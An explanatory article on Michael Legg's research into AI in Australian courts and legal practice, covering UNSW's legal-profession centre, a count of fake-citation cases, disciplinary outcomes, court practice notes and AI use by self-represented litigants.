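UNSW launched the Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession (CFLP) on 30 November 2023, with Legg as director. Neither the Law Society's page on the FLIP stream nor UNSW's launch announcement (2023) gives an end date for the stream. It most likely ended when the Law Society's five years of funding ran out, which would have been in about November 2022. The last annual topic was for that year. UNSW didn't describe the centre as the stream's successor in the announcement, but Legg directed both, Bell has continued to work with him, and the subjects overlap heavily.

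The centre has a wider purpose, and UNSW's *Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession* describes it as a forum for regulators, professional associations, law firms and courts that also offers research and executive courses. Legg said at the launch that the profession faced concerns about wellbeing and workplace culture as well as disruption from technology. He and David Field, chief legal counsel of Canon Oceania, lead a course for in-house lawyers.

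Much of the discussion takes place in invitation-only workshops. One in October 2025, "New skills for new suits", returned to what new lawyers need for practice and looked at how to combine technical expertise, interpersonal skills and digital competence. By then the emphasis had shifted somewhat from Legg's 2017 list. UNSW's *New centre helping lawyers work through AI risks and opportunities* (2024) stressed skills that set lawyers apart from AI, such as professional judgement and leadership. Emotional intelligence is on both lists, but introductory programming has probably dated faster now that AI can write code.

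At the fifth workshop, in October 2026, participants asked why AI was not reducing lawyers' workloads. According to UNSW's *Think Tank Workshops*, they answered that time saved on drafting can go into checking and supervision, often by somebody else. They also worried that junior lawyers would lose the routine work they learn from. These are the views of an invited group, and nobody measured the hours, but they suggest that a law firm could test whether AI saves time by counting the hours of everyone who handles a document, including the person who corrects it.

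The centre also holds an annual summit. The 2026 summit, held on 4 March, was about AI. Its speakers included an acting judge, the commissioner who oversees uniform regulation of legal services, and a panel of students. Legg, Bell and Vicki McNamara spoke about generative AI in litigation, including false citations and defective court filings. UNSW's *Legal leaders confront AI at 2026 Summit* (2026) lists the sponsors as Mary Technology and Harvey, which both sell AI tools to lawyers.

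UNSW does not say how much the sponsors paid. The centre promises the profession an "impartial platform", which is harder to guarantee when it takes money from companies with products to sell, especially while lawyers are deciding whether to buy them. Legg's own session gives some reassurance, since it dealt with what goes wrong when lawyers rely on such tools. The centre's audience could judge its impartiality better if UNSW published the amounts and said whether sponsors have any say over speakers or research.

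## What does he say about AI in courts and legal practice, and how well does it hold up?

Since the late 2010s Legg has argued that AI will help lawyers more than it will replace them. He and Felicity Bell wrote of "the AI-enhanced lawyer", who gives suitable tasks to software and keeps the work that needs judgement, empathy and ethics. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Legal Profession* (2020), they grouped what lawyers offer under expertise, ethics and being human. They attributed AI's limits to its data, its design, its cost and the fact that it is not a person.

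They were writing before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the point about expertise has held up worst. In 2020 it was reasonable to assume that writing a legal argument would stay a lawyer's job, but by late 2026 AI systems can research a question and draft a long document with little supervision.

In 2023, Legg said in Open Forum's *Judgement day* that legal advice should come from a lawyer because someone must apply the law to a client's circumstances and needs, and because AI has no duty to act in the client's best interest. The first argument is about ability, so it gets weaker as the software improves, but the second doesn't depend on how good the software is. Unlike a chatbot, a solicitor who gives bad advice can lose the right to practise and usually has insurance to pay for the damage.

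The argument from duty also has limits. Parliament could change the law, for instance by making software companies liable for bad advice. And the argument is little help to people who can't afford a lawyer, because nobody owes them those duties.

### Why people file fake law

Fake law means cases, quotations or statutes that generative AI has invented and somebody presents as real. The Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025) gives the example of a woman without a lawyer who cited a decision called *Crime and Misconduct Commission v Chapman* in a Queensland tribunal. Judge Dann could not find it in any database, so she asked ChatGPT, which described a non-existent Court of Appeal case in which a suspended solicitor, Mr Chapman, had argued that he would lose his livelihood.

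An answer like that is convincing because it has the sort of detail found in a real case. In *The Promise and the Peril of the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Legg, McNamara and Alimardani (2025) examined why people don't check. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. Another is "verification drift", a term coined by Armin Alimardani, who had seen law students ignore instructions on responsible use even after training and feedback. He explained in LSJ's *The siren's song of GenAI* that users start out cautious but grow confident as they read, until checking feels less necessary. He suspected that this happens partly because the output sounds authoritative and mixes wrong details with accurate ones.

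That fits some of the lawyers well. In *JNE24*, a 2025 migration case, a lawyer used Claude for research and Microsoft's Copilot to check the result, and later admitted to "an overconfidence in relying on AI Tools". The judge ordered him to pay A$8,371.30 personally.

This explanation fits people without lawyers less well. The Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession found that many of them lacked the skills or resources to check anything against a reliable source, so they had no habit of careful checking to lose. Lack of time also matters. A solicitor who filed false material generated by ChatGPT in *Valu*, another migration case, blamed ill health and time constraints, and a defendant in the New South Wales District Court said she had very little time to reply.

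### Counting the cases

While Legg was director of the Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession, Vicki McNamara led the centre's study to count such cases. From February 2024 the researchers searched public and commercial databases of court records in ten jurisdictions, including Australia, the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. They included a case only if the official record noted confirmed or suspected use of generative AI in material that a party filed or relied on, so they left out cases known only from the press. The Australian Academy of Law, of which Legg is a Fellow, paid for the research.

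They found 520 cases decided between January 2023 and September 2025, of which 319 were American and 87 Australian. About three-quarters of the decisions came in the first nine months of 2025.

| Who used the AI | Australia | Other nine jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-represented litigants | 68 (78%) | 283 (65%) |
| Lawyers | 10 (11%) | 129 (30%) |
| Others, such as expert witnesses | 9 (10%) | 21 (5%) |

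The researchers say these figures can't show how common misuse is. A judge may notice a fake case early and have it corrected without mentioning it in the judgment, or may never notice it. Many Australian decisions are also not published. Australian courts, excluding tribunals, finalised about 1.2 million cases in 2023–24, so 87 cases over almost three years could mean that misuse is rare or that hardly any of it reaches the record.

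Comparing countries is just as risky. Anyone can read documents filed in American federal courts, while in Australia researchers mostly have to rely on what judges choose to write and publish. This difference in access may explain some of the gap between 11% and 30% for lawyers. In one South Australian case, the tribunal announced that it had referred someone to the regulator for citing fake cases, but the matter was not in the official case records when the researchers finished.

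The 78% figure also doesn't show that people without lawyers are more careless than lawyers. That comparison would require knowing how many people in each group used AI, including those who used it well. The dataset also mixes admitted AI use with use that a judge only suspected, and bad citations and rambling submissions existed long before ChatGPT.

The study does establish that the problems go beyond fake citations to include weak legal reasoning and defective documents. The researchers also found "flooding", in which a party files far more material than the court or the other side can reasonably deal with, a problem that checking citations does not address.

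The count is now more than a year old. Neilson (August 2026) wrote in *Blame the chatbot* that misuse had become "a fixture of Australian courtrooms" and of the disciplinary investigations that follow, which suggests the count has kept growing.

### What happened to "Mr Dayal"

One of the ten Australian lawyers was a Victorian solicitor known by the pseudonym Mr Dayal, because the court concealed his name. In a family law case in 2024, he used an AI research tool built into LEAP, software for running law firms, to produce a list of cases with summaries. He gave the list to the court without checking it, and the cases were fictitious.

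Dayal admitted he had not understood how the tool worked. He apologised, paid the other side's costs and told his professional insurer. Judge Humphreys still referred him to the Victorian regulator in August 2024, saying the referral was in the public interest and not a punishment.

The regulator's response was much harsher than the judge's. It changed the lawyer's practising certificate so that he could no longer run his own practice or handle clients' money. He could work only as an employee, under supervision for two years. The regulator published its decision in September 2025, about a year after the judgment. According to Neilson, he was the first Australian lawyer to be sanctioned for submitting fake citations.

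The case supports Legg's argument about duties well, because there was a lawyer to pay the wasted costs and a regulator who could stop him from working unsupervised. It is also a warning about professional software, since the fake cases came from a product sold to law firms, not a free chatbot.

### Four possible remedies

Legg and colleagues considered education, certification, sanctions and prohibition. Certification here means a signed statement about AI use, not the class action certification Legg had proposed earlier. The Australian cases give some idea of how each measure would work.

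Legg has long favoured education. In *AI is creating fake legal cases and making its way into real courtrooms*, Legg and McNamara (2024) asked for technology competence to become part of lawyers' compulsory continuing training, along with court rules and professional guidance. Education is inexpensive, and it helps people who don't know that a chatbot can invent a case. But Alimardani's own finding, that his students failed to check even after training, is an argument against relying on education alone.

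Certification makes the person signing stop and think just before filing, and it removes the excuse of not knowing. But people can sign without checking, and an honest statement doesn't improve a bad document. In *May v Costaras* (2025), a woman representing herself told the New South Wales Court of Appeal that she had used AI, but most of the cases she cited had little or nothing to do with the appeal, and at least one did not exist. In *Wang v Moutidis* (2025), a man also disclosed his use of AI, and the judge disregarded his written submissions and decided the case on what he had said aloud.

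Certifying only that "all citations are real" would leave out most of what the judge in *JNE24* said a lawyer must do. Besides confirming that a case exists, the lawyer must read it, make sure that it supports the argument, and find out whether a higher court has overturned it.

Sanctions give lawyers a strong reason to check AI output, and they can compensate the other side. So far they have been uneven. Dayal lost his right to run a practice after apologising and paying, while in *Murray* (2025) the judge made a law firm pay costs but did not refer it to the regulator, because he blamed inexperience and poor supervision for the false citations. Sanctions work less well on people without lawyers, who have no licence to lose and whose misuse seems mostly accidental. Judges usually warn them and disregard the material, although some of these litigants have lost their cases and had to pay costs.

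A complete ban on AI would be very hard to enforce, because a judge can't reliably tell whether a person or AI wrote a competent paragraph. It would also take away a tool from people who have no other help. A ban limited to certain documents makes more sense. For example, a witness statement is supposed to be the witness's own account, so using AI to write it can undermine it even if every word is accurate.

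For law firms, a second reader looks like the best protection against verification drift. The Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession recommends human review of any document prepared using AI, followed by approval from a senior lawyer. A reader who has not spent hours using the chatbot is less likely to have come to trust it. Review can still fail, as it did in a 2025 criminal case in Victoria. The defence filed a document containing fictitious quotations and non-existent cases, then a revised version that also had errors, and the prosecution checked neither before they reached the judge.

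### What the courts have adopted

New South Wales uses both certification and a partial ban. The Supreme Court of NSW's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2024) (Practice Note SC Gen 23) has applied to all proceedings there since 3 February 2025. As issued, it bars anyone from using generative AI to produce the content of affidavits or witness statements, and experts need the court's permission to use it in drafting their reports. Lawyers and self-represented litigants may use it for written submissions, but the author must state in the document that the citations exist and are accurate. The Land and Environment Court and the District Court also adopted the note, McNamara reported in LSJ's *Generative AI uses and abuses in litigation*.

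The practice note came out eight months after Legg and McNamara had called for court rules, but many others were worried about the same problem, so the timing is weak evidence that they influenced it. There is better evidence that the court knew of the later study. According to UNSW's *GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025), the Chief Justice mentioned the study in an update on a review of the note, though this doesn't show that the study changed any rule.

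In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Legg, Felicity Bell and colleagues published a guide to AI decision-making for judges and tribunal members. The main worry then was software that scores or predicts, such as tools that estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. The risk that a party's submissions might contain invented cases came later.

In 2025 he also made a submission to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's inquiry into AI in courts and tribunals. The commission devoted a chapter, *Court user guidelines to support safe use of AI*, to guidance for people who use the courts. Legg's centre wants something similar, but guidance is such a common answer that the overlap can't be credited to him. The chapter describes guidelines under which lawyers should disclose AI use to clients and be prepared to tell the court if asked. This is a lighter duty than in New South Wales, where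 the author must include the statement without being asked.

The centre had also recommended that Australian courts harmonise their rules and use standard wording for disclosure, but they had not done so by September 2026. *Learned Friend or just a Large Language Model?* (Williams, Roe and colleagues, 2026), a survey by lawyers at Legg's old firm, Clayton Utz, found that courts were still developing their own approaches. A lawyer who works in several states has to learn each set of rules, and people who represent themselves may not know the rules exist. The Queensland tribunal thought the woman who cited the Chapman case did not know about them.

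### Can AI help people who have no lawyer?

Legg (2025) warned in *Australians are using AI in their court cases* that AI could cost people money and lose them their case. The article first appeared in The Conversation on 29 September 2025 as "More people are using AI in court, not a lawyer". He cited a slightly earlier count from his centre, of 84 Australian cases with 66 self-represented litigants. He accepted that the temptation to use AI was understandable, but concluded that it was not a good answer to the lack of affordable legal help, "at least, not yet".

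A case in the Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal, shows what he was worried about. A Mr Deysel asked ChatGPT about losing his job. It told him that his employer had broken several laws and that he should see a lawyer or a union, which he did not do. He filed his claim late and asked for more time. The tribunal refused, calling the proceedings "hopeless".

Even so, the centre's cases are weak evidence for a general conclusion. A person who used AI to understand a court form, or to write a clear and accurate letter, would probably never appear in the data. Legg also compares AI with a trained lawyer, when many of these people are choosing between AI and no help. He is right that they need affordable legal services, but that doesn't help somebody with a hearing next month. A fair test would compare the case outcomes of people who used AI with those of similar people who had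 no help.

JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI*, based on research in Britain, found that chatbot users were more likely to be young, male and employed. If that is also true in Australia, AI may be reaching people who already had some advantages, and older people may benefit less.

Anand Shah and Joshua Levy studied US federal courts and argued that AI had led more people to represent themselves. These cases also had more motions, the formal requests that a judge must deal with, according to 404 Media's *People using AI to represent themselves in court are clogging the system*. Getting more people into court improves access, at least if their claims are good. But judges have limited time, so if every case takes longer, everyone waits longer.

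Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, takes a position close to Legg's. In *May v Costaras*, he said that generative AI may improve access to justice, but that the case showed the need for "judicial vigilance". Another judge in the case thought that AI in untrained hands was likely to add cost and complexity "without appreciable benefit". Bell wrote in his *Book review* (2025) that people who want to embrace the technology must know its limitations and consider who is responsible for its errors.

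Bell knows that lawyers have been too suspicious of technology before. In Bell (2025), *Change at the Bar and the Great Challenge of Gen AI*, a speech to barristers, he recalled that video links once met "great hostility". His concern about AI is partly about the value of human contact. In a September 2026 speech published by the Supreme Court of NSW (2026), he praised the lawyers who gave face-to-face help within days of the Bondi terror attack. A frightened person may well need help in person, but most legal problems are less dramatic, and many people would be satisfied with a correct answer.

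Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior English judge, is more enthusiastic and urged the legal world to adopt AI in an August 2026 lecture. Supporters of that view can point to Gregory Baker, a casual university worker who represented himself in the Fair Work Commission in 2026, reportedly with the help of AI agents (software that carries out a series of tasks by itself). Baker won a permanent part-time position. The ruling was the commission's first in a worker's favour under 2024 rules that let casual employees move to permanent jobs.

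Porter (2026), in *The rise of the AI-driven modern lawyer*, called the outcome an exception and argued that representing oneself takes legal knowledge and judgement that a subscription can't supply. One win doesn't settle the matter, because Baker had worked consistently during semesters for three years and might have won without software. Deysel's defeat doesn't settle it either, because his claim was late and he ignored the advice to get help, so he might have lost anyway.

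Legg's "not yet" fairly described the free chatbots that people were taking to court in 2025. It describes the best systems at the end of 2026 less well, because they can do much more of the research and checking themselves. His view that somebody must answer for what gets filed still holds. People without a lawyer are still responsible for what they file, even if they can't tell a real case from a fake one.
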